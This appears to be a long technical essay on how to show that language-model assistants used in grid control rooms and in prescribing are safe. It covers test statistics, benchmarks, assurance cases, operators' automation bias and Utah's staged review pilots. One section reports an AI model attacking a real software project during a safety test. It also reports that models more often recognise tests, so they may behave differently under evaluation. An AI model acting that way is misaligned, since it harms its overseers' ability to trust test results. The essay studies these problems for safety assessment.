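If the gate misses 1 in 100 catastrophic proposals and the operator misses 1 in 10 of those that get past it, the control-room assistant may make at most 1.4 catastrophic proposals in 100,000. A utility that relies on this limit has to show that the assistant meets it. The most direct way is to run the assistant many times and count the failures.

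### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the assistant fails on a fraction *p* of its proposals and gets through *n* independent tests without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit, which is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

So 100 clean tests support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, and 1,000 clean tests support 0.3%.

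In the Greek study, the four rules held in all 1,416 runs. Mylonas and colleagues report this as an approximate lower limit of 99.8% on compliance, which means an upper limit of about 0.2% on the chance of a violation per run. But those runs used only 118 different tasks. If only the 118 tasks count as independent, the upper limit rises to 2.5%. The main model did less well than the layer that enforced the rules. It succeeded in 93.7% of its 590 runs and failed in about 37.

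Meeting the grid target requires about 220,000 proposals without a failure, or 30 years of service at 7,300 proposals a year. One failure would raise that to about 346,000 proposals, or 47 years.

Thirty control rooms could collect the same evidence in one year if they all used the same assistant on similar networks and kept the same model throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that results from earlier versions of a machine learning model probably can't be carried over, because nobody can explain the models well enough. The test would therefore end early if the supplier retired the model after 11 months.

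The insulin agent's target is easier to test. It allows 2.7 dangerous settings per 100,000 adjustments, so showing that the agent meets it would take about 110,000 adjustments with no dangerous settings. A trial with 1,000 patients would reach that number in under four months. However, the roughly 110 adjustments from each patient would be far from independent, and somebody would have to recognise a dangerous setting even if it happened to do no harm.

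### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

In the early 1990s two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

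Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to measure how fast programs improved and extrapolate from there. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor with no prior opinion should expect after a period *t₀* without failure. The chance of a further period *t* without failure is

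*t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*)

After one clean year, the assistant would have an even chance of a clean second year and a one in four chance of staying clean for the next three years. An assessor who wants to claim much more than this must already have strong beliefs about the assistant's reliability before the test. In one example, an assessor who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it typically runs for a million hours before failing essentially has to believe that claim before testing.

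Butler and Finelli's conclusion concerns failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour, so people go too far when they cite these papers, as they often do, as proof that nobody can measure software reliability. The assistant is allowed one catastrophic proposal in ten years, or about 1 in 90,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. The gate and the operator reduce the reliability required of the assistant to a level where testing is slow and expensive but not unreasonable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that others had credited them with fixed numerical limits they had never proposed. The reliability an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

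Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating SIL 4 software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the lowest failure rates.

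### Starting from a belief

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Nobody could justify a complete prior for a new language-model supervisor. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior. For example, the assessor might state only 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The assessor then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit this statement.

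Suppose the assessor believes, with confidence θ, that the assistant is ten times better than it needs to be, so that at most 1 in 730,000 of its proposals is catastrophic. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly that rate and the rest just above the permitted limit of 1 in 73,000. After *n* clean proposals, the odds that the assistant meets its target are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.9*n*/73,000)

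For 95% confidence, these odds have to reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence before testing | Clean proposals needed | Years of service |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61,000 | 8 |
| 80% | 126,000 | 17 |
| 50% | 239,000 | 33 |
| 10% | 417,000 | 57 |

Strong prior confidence in a system saves decades of testing, but it needs evidence. For a relay, that evidence comes from thousands of similar relays. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence, before testing, that a language model gives catastrophic advice less than once in 730,000 proposals. An assessor who has good reason to be sceptical at the start needs more testing than the simple rule suggests.

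These calculations assume that test results are independent. But a storm can produce a series of similar situations, and a model that misreads the first may misread them all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. It finds that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of good results eventually lowers it. In some scenarios, a perfect record even gives less confidence than one with a few failures, because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters, while a perfect record leaves open the possibility that a cluster has yet to start.

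### Whether simulation solves the problem

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that make decisions infrequently and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes ten decisions a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their reliability target, but one that makes a single decision a day needs 16 months. They set this exception aside because flight controls make decisions too often to qualify, but it does apply to language-model supervisors, which make decisions much less often. If a model supervising a power grid takes a minute to respond in each simulated test, 100 computers could run 220,000 tests in under two days.

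Someone then has to decide whether each answer was right, which would take an engineer about 20 years of full-time work at ten minutes per answer. Testers therefore judge the answers with software called a test oracle. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the simulator and the oracle then matter more than the number of tests.

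*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) contains 41 types of grid-engineering task, from calculating fault currents to restoring service, and uses software called an oracle to check each answer by recalculating the physics. In one task, three agents correctly identified the faulty section of a network, but the oracle marked them wrong because an indexing error in its code had put a fault indicator on the wrong side of the fault. The benchmark's self-checks had missed the error because its reference solutions came from the same code. Trashchenkov now recommends treating a failure shared by every agent as a likely sign of a faulty test. This can expose an oracle that rejects correct answers, but not one that approves a dangerous switching action, because no agent would appear to fail and prompt someone to check the oracle.

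The simulated situations also have to resemble the real ones and occur in the same proportions, because Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A utility could replay several years of its own records, but those contain few severe storms and probably no cascading failure.

Testers can deliberately include more rare events and correct for this afterwards. If all the danger lies in the 1% of proposals made during storms, as in the earlier example, the assistant meets its overall target when fewer than 1 in 730 of those proposals is catastrophic. About 2,200 storm tests without a catastrophic proposal would show that, a hundredth of the number otherwise needed. But testers have to know in advance where the danger lies, and the simulator has to be accurate in the conditions for which engineers have the least data.

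It is also tempting to multiply scenarios by rewording them. Survey statisticians adjust for related samples with a simple formula. If testers word each scenario in *m* ways and the results for one scenario have a correlation of ρ, then *n* tests are worth only about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,200 scenarios, 100 wordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 220,000 tests are worth about 4,400. The rewordings are still useful for finding out whether the phrasing of an alarm changes the advice.

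Recording live results avoids the simulator, but when an operator rejects a proposal, nobody sees what effect it would have had. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a safety monitor in a car, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. The paper also shows that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A useful log for the assistant would therefore distinguish missed overloads from needless warnings.

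### Benchmarks of grid agents in 2026

Researchers published several tests of language-model agents on grid engineering in 2026. Most cover studies that engineers do at a desk, which are easier than the assistant's job in one respect because no alarms are sounding.

In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a standard model network. The agent may simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before submitting a list of 20. Hidden software compares this list with the 20 worst pairs. Each agent attempted eight versions of the problem with different loads and generation.

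| Method | Worst 20 pairs found and confirmed by simulation |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: simulate the pairs that carry the most power | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 had access to the ranking tool behind the simple rule, so it could have matched the rule's score by simulating the top 80 pairs on the tool's list. Command-R found some severe cases but usually failed to submit a list. None of the language models tried to fix the problems they found, although they had a tool for that. The test covers only overloaded lines, not voltage, and newer models would probably score higher. It still shows why a utility should compare an assistant with the best simple method, not just with random choice.

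The results in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) look much better. In one task, agents had at most five attempts to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. In the other task, agents ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the worst three and tested remedies.

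| Model | Successful runs out of ten, short-circuit task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 |

All ten runs gave the same model the same problem, so a score of nine means that the model failed once on a problem it solved the other nine times. Most of the failures by Haiku and Qwen were errors in operating the simulation software rather than in judging the faults. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and they are weak evidence of how the model would perform on any other network or set of faults.

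The models all erred in the same direction on one fault, which is more worrying than their scores. The five models that completed the task estimated that the lowest voltage would be between 68% and 72% of normal, but the simulation gave 66%. All five had drawn on the same stored cases and underestimated how severe the fault was. A utility that took a vote among several models would have still got the wrong answer and been more confident in it.

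On Trashchenkov's 41 tasks, the strongest agents scored close to the maximum, and GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to all the newly generated cases. These cases are small enough to calculate directly, and succeeding once on each puts an upper limit of about 7% on the failure rate. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 with one agent program and 0.44 with another, so a supplier's score for the model alone is poor evidence about the assistant a utility has built with it.

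In *PowerBench* (2026), models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures came after the agent had already retrieved the data it needed, so better access to data would not fix them.

These benchmarks are useful for rejecting weak models and finding weaknesses in strong ones, but none provides even a thousandth of the evidence that the grid target requires.

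### When the model recognises a test

The number of failures in testing indicates reliability in service only if the model behaves the same way in both. That was a safe assumption for a relay, but it may not be for a language model. In July 2026 an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In October the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that newer Claude models attacked less in replays of the scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would appear outside a test.

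A grid assistant could be more careful when it recognises a test, for example by running an extra power-flow calculation, even if it has no obvious reason to deceive its testers. A standard test network is easy to recognise because it appears in hundreds of published papers. Round numbers, tidy alarm texts and unusually frequent emergencies would also show that the scenario is a test.

Testers can make this less likely by feeding recorded data through the real interface, with its gaps and typing errors, and by spacing emergencies realistically. It is even better to run the assistant in shadow mode in the real control room. The utility can then compare its behavior in the two settings. If the assistant checks its work in 99% of tests but only 80% of shadow cases, the test results don't reliably show how it behaves in the control room.

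### Evidence about how developers built the component

Because testing alone falls short, IEC 61508 and the aviation standards have traditionally also relied on the development process. Littlewood and Strigini found this evidence weak in 1993. If a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, the next product still has a one in ten chance of failing. In 2011 they called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following its methods proves about a finished system.

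They also suggested that good practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at a particular low rate. This helps with a gate, which may be simple enough to have no faults, but not with a language model, which nobody expects to be perfect.

The most developed attempt to extend process evidence to machine learning comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an approach called learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper. Since a trained network has no lines of code to trace to requirements, learning assurance examines the data and the training. The last column of the table below applies the main steps to a control-room assistant that uses a supplier's general-purpose model.

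| Step | What the developer does | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | States what the model must do and its operating conditions, the range of situations in which it may be used | Possible for a short list of actions, but not for free text |
| Data | Shows that the training and test data are correct, complete and representative | Fails for the training data, which the supplier gathered for general use and rarely discloses |
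| Training | Records and justifies the design of the model and how it learned | Fails, because the supplier made these choices and may keep them secret |
| Verification | Measures performance and stability on data kept out of training | Partly possible, if the utility generates new test cases that the model cannot have seen |
| Implementation | Shows that the installed model behaves like the trained one | Possible for a model on the utility's own computers, but not for one that the supplier hosts |
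| Integration | Tests the model inside the complete system | Possible |

The method's two core steps, data and training, are the ones that fail. A utility that trains a supplier's model further on its own switching records can document those records, but the model's earlier training will still influence its advice. Downloading the model solves the implementation problem but not the data and training problems.

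EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It would cover the control-room assistant but not an insulin agent that acts alone. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which turned this work into draft specifications. Two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been writing a matching process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. They limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of unlabelled text, so the first edition would not cover them even once it is finished.

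Al-Refai and colleagues want a graded certification scheme for AI agents, modelled on those in aviation and the car industry. The grading would transfer easily, but the evidence behind each grade would be hard to get. Suppliers of general-purpose models would have to open their data and training records to assessors, and they have little commercial reason to do so for a few hundred control rooms.

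### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence from tests, analysis or records. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around such a case and does not prescribe a particular design or test. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides argument templates for machine-learning components, from safety requirements through data and training to deployment. Its data and training stages pose the same problem as EASA's.

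Suppose the utility wants the assistant to propose changes in generator output of up to 50 megawatts, which it sends after the operator approves. The main claim is that these proposals will cause at most one catastrophic action in 10,000 years while no more than one line is out of service. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assessor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A. At most 1 in 1,000 proposals is catastrophic | 3,000 simulated scenarios without a catastrophic proposal | The scenarios are 300 situations in ten wordings each |
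| B. The gate misses at most 1 in 7,300 catastrophic proposals | Tests against a more detailed simulator, and failure data for the hardware | Both simulators take line ratings from the same database |
| C. The operator misses at most 1 in 10 of the rest | Planted errors in simulator sessions | Operators knew that the session was a test |
| D. The assistant stays within its operating conditions | Software disables it when a second line fails | The software relies on breaker positions, which may be out of date |

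Engineers call such an objection a defeater, a reason why the claim could be false even though the evidence is true. A good assessor looks for defeaters before checking any arithmetic. For claim A, if the ten wordings always produce the same result, the utility has only 300 independent tests, which support a limit of 1 in 100. To meet the same overall target, the gate would then have to miss no more than 1 in 73,000 catastrophic proposals, which is close to the lowest failure rate that can be claimed under IEC 61508. The utility can write another 2,700 scenarios, build a much better gate or ask for less authority.

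The assessor should also check the case for gaps. It contains no claim about omissions, and the table contains no evidence for the assumption that the layers fail independently.

Assurance cases have a poor record on very unlikely accidents. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses of such accidents "are so often wrong", and stresses that wickedness is not the explanation. The people who write a case generally believe in the system and look for evidence that supports it. A language model can now produce a fluent case in an afternoon, which makes it more important that someone else is paid to look for its flaws.

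### What evidence a standard could accept

Shadow operation probably gives the most evidence for the effort in the case of the control-room assistant. Six months would produce 3,650 proposals on the utility's own network, and if none was catastrophic, the upper limit on the rate of catastrophic proposals would be about 1 in 1,200. That is far above 1.4 in 100,000, but it is close to claim A and based on real data. A standard could combine shadow operation with simulation of the rare conditions that six months would miss, and require more evidence as the model's authority grows.

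| Rung | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the protection around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Several hundred different scenarios, with omissions counted separately | Alarms that work without the model, and a software check of every figure |
| Recommend, or act after approval | About 3,000 independent scenarios, many of them from rare conditions, and six months in shadow mode | An independently tested gate, and a measured catch rate for the people who review proposals |
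| Act unless vetoed, or act alone | The same, followed by service in stages | A gate that meets the whole target even if the model's proposals are always wrong |
| Override other controllers | No feasible amount is enough | None, because the override removes the protection |

A component that only recommends also needs a gate, because an operator may follow its advice without much thought. For models that act alone, Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed for autonomous vehicles. Operation begins on a small scale, where even an unreliable system could do little damage, and expands as the system builds a record of safe operation. After a clinical trial and a competency test like the one the FDA is considering, the insulin agent could start with 50 patients and daily checks by a clinician.

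For every reliability claim, the standard should require developers to state the model's version, instructions and tools, the operating conditions, the number of independent scenarios and the method of judging answers. Developers should also have to report each type of failure separately. An assessor should create at least some of the scenarios, keep them secret until the test, and count repeated runs and rewordings only as evidence of consistency. Evidence about how the model was developed could earn a developer some credit if the model's supplier lets an independent body inspect its training data and methods. Without that access, the standard should treat the model as a component of unknown origin and base approval on tests of the exact version in use.

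## Giving human operators a real chance to catch errors

In its assurance case, the utility assumed that the operator would catch nine in ten of the catastrophic proposals that get past the gate. Nearly every rule for supervisory systems relies on a person in this way. NERC's position is that the operator should have the final input, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people do this job well.

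In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But when almost nothing happens, people's attention drops within about half an hour. They also lose skills they rarely use, yet they usually have to take over when the process is in an abnormal state that demands more skill.

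Operators would get very little practice at catching the control-room assistant's errors. If one in a thousand of its proposals is wrong and ten operators share the desk, each would see a wrong one about once every 16 months.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases.

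### Experiments on over-reliance

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
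|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product was fictitious, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than the assistant's proposals should be. The result is still a concern because the radiologists had 12 chances to notice that the suggestions were unreliable, and operators would have far fewer.

Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and let them consult GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors, and about 70% of each group chose to consult the model. Physicians in the flawed-advice group were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate than the others, as Amoei, Poenaru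 and Fraser (2026) report in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. Because the comparison group had correct advice, part of that gap may come from the help it received rather than from harm caused by the errors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions unaided, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Collecting the unaided answers first makes it easier to isolate the harm from seeing the model's answer.

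In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these. When they thought none of the sources supported the model, they kept it in 23 of 25 decisions, but when they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, these physicians had worked out the right answer before they saw the advice, an advantage most people who approve proposals lack.

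If the control-room operator also deferred in 17 of 48 cases, they would miss about 1 error in 3 instead of 1 in 10. The assistant's permitted rate of catastrophic proposals would then fall from 14 in a million to about 4 in a million.

### When the model's help improved decisions

The same physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right ones to wrong ones. The model was usually right, so even rather uncritical use of it helped.

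Randomised trials of access to a model have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises this trial and two later ones:

- In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.
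- In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.
- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnoses whether it came before or after the physician's own opinion.

In the two later trials, physicians with the model did not clearly do better than the model alone.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign that physicians over-relied on a chatbot's reports. An attempt to tell from physicians' notes which of them had received a report on the patient did hardly better than chance, so they had probably not copied the chatbot's conclusions. But the analysis did not measure whether they would have caught a serious error.

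An assistant can therefore raise average accuracy and still weaken the check on its own errors. A safety argument that counts the operator as a separate layer depends only on how well that check works. The trials tested physicians, mostly on written cases and without interruptions, so operators could well catch a smaller share of errors during a disturbance.

### What a reviewer needs

An approval counts as a check only if the person has time, independent information, skill, the authority to refuse, and few enough requests to examine each one. The last column covers a hypothetical version of the insulin agent that asks the patient to approve each new setting.

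| Need | Control-room operator | Patient approving an insulin setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to finish a check before the action has to start | A request in the early evening, not at bedtime |
| Independent information | Measurements and a power-flow result that do not pass through the assistant | A finger-prick reading and the last setting the clinic approved |
| Skill | Regular shifts without the assistant | Practice in adjusting doses, and a clinic to call |
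| Authority | No penalty for refusing, even when it costs money | A "keep the present setting" button as prominent as "accept" |
| Few requests | A limit on proposals per hour | Requests only for changes that matter |

The model's explanations cannot replace independent information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

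Whether the human or the model answers first also matters. In a sample of 58 cases from the Everett trial, the model gave every diagnosis on the physician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. To keep the opinions separate, Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. A control room could do the same for planned switching. The model would also have to answer without seeing the operator's view, or its agreement would be weak evidence that the operator is right.

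### A procedure for designing approval

1. List each type of action that needs approval, and the latest moment at which it would still work.
2. Ask operators to check sample proposals, some of them wrong, and measure how long they need to find the errors. Plan for a slow check, not an average one.
3. Use shift logs to work out how many minutes operators have for reviewing, both on quiet days and during past disturbances.
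4. Divide those minutes by the time for one check. If the assistant sends more proposals than that, limit the number, add a reviewer or take the action away from the assistant.
5. Decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For most actions this should be the stored fallback plan.
6. Design the screen so that the operator sees the independent measurements, and records an intended action where time allows, before the proposal appears.
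7. Plant wrong proposals in simulated shifts and measure the share that operators catch, separately for each type of action and workload.
8. Repeat the test after any large change to the assistant, the screens or the staffing.

Many designs will fail at the fourth step. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and a shift lasts 12 hours. The other figures are also illustrative.

| | Quiet shift | One hour of a disturbance |
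|---|---|---|
| Operator's minutes free for review | 180 | 15 |
| Proposals from the assistant | 10 | 12 |
| Minutes needed to check them all | 100 | 120 |
| Proposals the operator can check properly | 10 | 1 |

On the quiet shift, the operator has time to spare, though proposals will sometimes overlap. If they arrive at random, there is a 13% chance that another appears during any ten-minute check. In the disturbance, the operator has 75 seconds for each proposal. An operator who checks one properly, with a 90% chance of catching an error in it, and approves the other 11 unchecked would miss more than nine in ten of the wrong proposals. The gate would then have to meet almost the whole safety target by itself.

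Better screens might cut the check to three minutes, which would let the operator examine five of the 12 proposals. A second certified operator who only reviewed proposals could examine all of them in 36 minutes. But that is still too slow for an overload like the one in the earlier example, where the assistant's proposal was usable only for the first five minutes. The operators would have to approve plans for such events in advance, along with the conditions under which each plan applies.

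Staff at California's grid operator, CAISO, already handle more than 700 new outage requests a day, which take about 40 hours of analysts' time, according to Khuhro (2026) in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. That is about 3.4 minutes per request. Khuhro works for OATI, whose Genie product is now in regular use at CAISO after a trial. Each night, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and reviewers keep the final authority.

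Khuhro describes an industry panel where someone asked how to find the events that a model misses. Part of the answer was that humans in the loop provide a second line of defence. They can do that only if they still look at the requests Genie did not flag. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of 50 flagged requests, they would have about two minutes for each unflagged one.

### The case for less human involvement

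A reviewer who adds delay and catches nothing makes a system less safe. Suppose that a share *w* of proposals is wrong, that the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, and that waiting makes a share *d* of the correct proposals too late to work. If a late action does as much harm as a wrong one, review helps only when

*wc* > (1 − *w*)*d*

On a quiet day, *d* is close to zero, so almost any reviewer helps. In a disturbance, the assistant might be wrong one time in 50 and the operator might catch half of those errors, which would prevent harm in 1% of cases. If review delayed 5% of the correct proposals until they were too late, it would do nearly five times as much harm as good.

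Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, makes a similar argument about medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, the company's founders wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk" because 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication. Faster renewals could address only part of that problem, since one of the founders attributes about 30% of it to difficulty getting prescriptions, including cost.

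The American College of Physicians replied that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A reviewer who only compares the AI's answer with the record would miss that chance. Counting corrected errors therefore understates what a good reviewer does, and a hurried reviewer gives less protection than the word "review" suggests.

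The inequality is a good argument against requiring a slow human check before a fast decision, but a much weaker one for letting a language model act alone, because conventional automation, which engineers can verify, can carry out a plan that operators approved beforehand. A low catch rate may also result from the design. If operators miss errors because they get 75 seconds per proposal, the first remedy is to send them fewer proposals.

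In some trials, physicians added little to the model's own score, which suggests that routine review may eventually be wasted effort for some tasks. But average scores reveal little about rare, extreme errors, which a person might catch at a glance. Removing a reviewer is reasonable when tests with planted errors show that the reviewer adds little and the gate can meet the whole target alone.

### How Utah withdraws review in stages

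Utah is testing a way to reduce human review gradually. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app diagnoses acne and prescribes skin treatments without an office visit. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe the pilot's three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
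|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it is sent | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months, makes the company responsible for monitoring and states that it is not an endorsement. To advance, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases, with no serious adverse events and no missed "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as minors and pregnant women. The state must also approve each advance in writing. Nolla must report a severe event within 24 hours, which pauses automatic prescribing and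 restores full review.

By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record supports only modest claims:

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 100 fails | Chance if 1 in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

A system with a 1% failure rate could easily get through 100 cases without a failure. After 500 cases without one, a rate that high is very unlikely, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still probably go undetected. That may be acceptable for acne cream, because most mistakes would be mild and reversible. The control-room assistant would reach 500 proposals in 25 days, and an upper limit of 0.6% on its failure rate would allow about 44 failures a year.

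The agreement target is more useful for screening out a poor system than for showing that a good one is safe. If the app's true agreement rate were 90%, it would have a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100 cases. But the target allows five disagreements, and one of them could be dangerous even if the other four were matters of taste.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In Doctronic's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician looked at the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97% of the renewals. The AI would miss a 95% target by the first count but meet it by the second, so the rule has to specify how to count. The second method is also biased towards approval, because nobody sought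 another opinion on the renewals the first physician had accepted.

The third stage would find rare errors slowly. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was wrong, the monthly sample would include a wrong prescription about once every ten months. By then, the app would have written about ten wrong ones. Side effects would reveal some of these sooner, but not prescriptions that were merely ineffective.

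Utah's Doctronic pilot originally let the AI move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. A utility should likewise count each type of action separately, since a clean record on small generator changes is poor evidence that the AI can switch lines safely. The utility would also have to keep enough trained reviewers on call to restore full review after a serious error, which limits the staff time it can save.

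### Turning oversight into a performance requirement

A standard could set a maximum miss rate and have the utility measure it, instead of only requiring a qualified person to be present. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than 1 in 10 wrong proposals, a utility would have to plant 29, and operators would have to catch them all. If operators missed one, the test would need 46 planted errors, and if they missed two, 61. These figures assume independent tests, so the utility should spread the errors over many operators and shifts. It should plant half of them during simulated disturbances and calculate separate results for disturbances and normal operation.

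The planted errors must also be ones the gate would pass, because those are the only errors operators see in actual use. A test with obvious mistakes would overstate how much protection operators provide.

People and models may also find the same cases difficult. In a worked example by Amoei and colleagues, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinicians therefore err on 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong, about twice their usual rate, even before its advice can mislead them. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a model and suggest, as an example, a limit of 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. At that limit, clinicians and a model with independent errors would pass only 3%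 of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits, so few hospitals or control rooms could run a conclusive test alone.

By default, the safety case should assume that human review does not reduce risk. If the reviewer passes a test with planted errors, the safety case could claim that review reduces risk by up to a factor of ten, the same limit that IEC 61511 sets for ordinary control equipment used as a protection layer. A larger claim would be very hard to support, because even showing a miss rate of 1 in 100 would require the reviewer to catch about 300 planted errors without missing any.

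That credit should apply only at the workload the utility tested. If operators passed the test with four proposals an hour, software outside the assistant should hold back the fifth proposal and start the fallback plan when that proposal's deadline arrives.

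## Limiting what attackers and the model itself can reach

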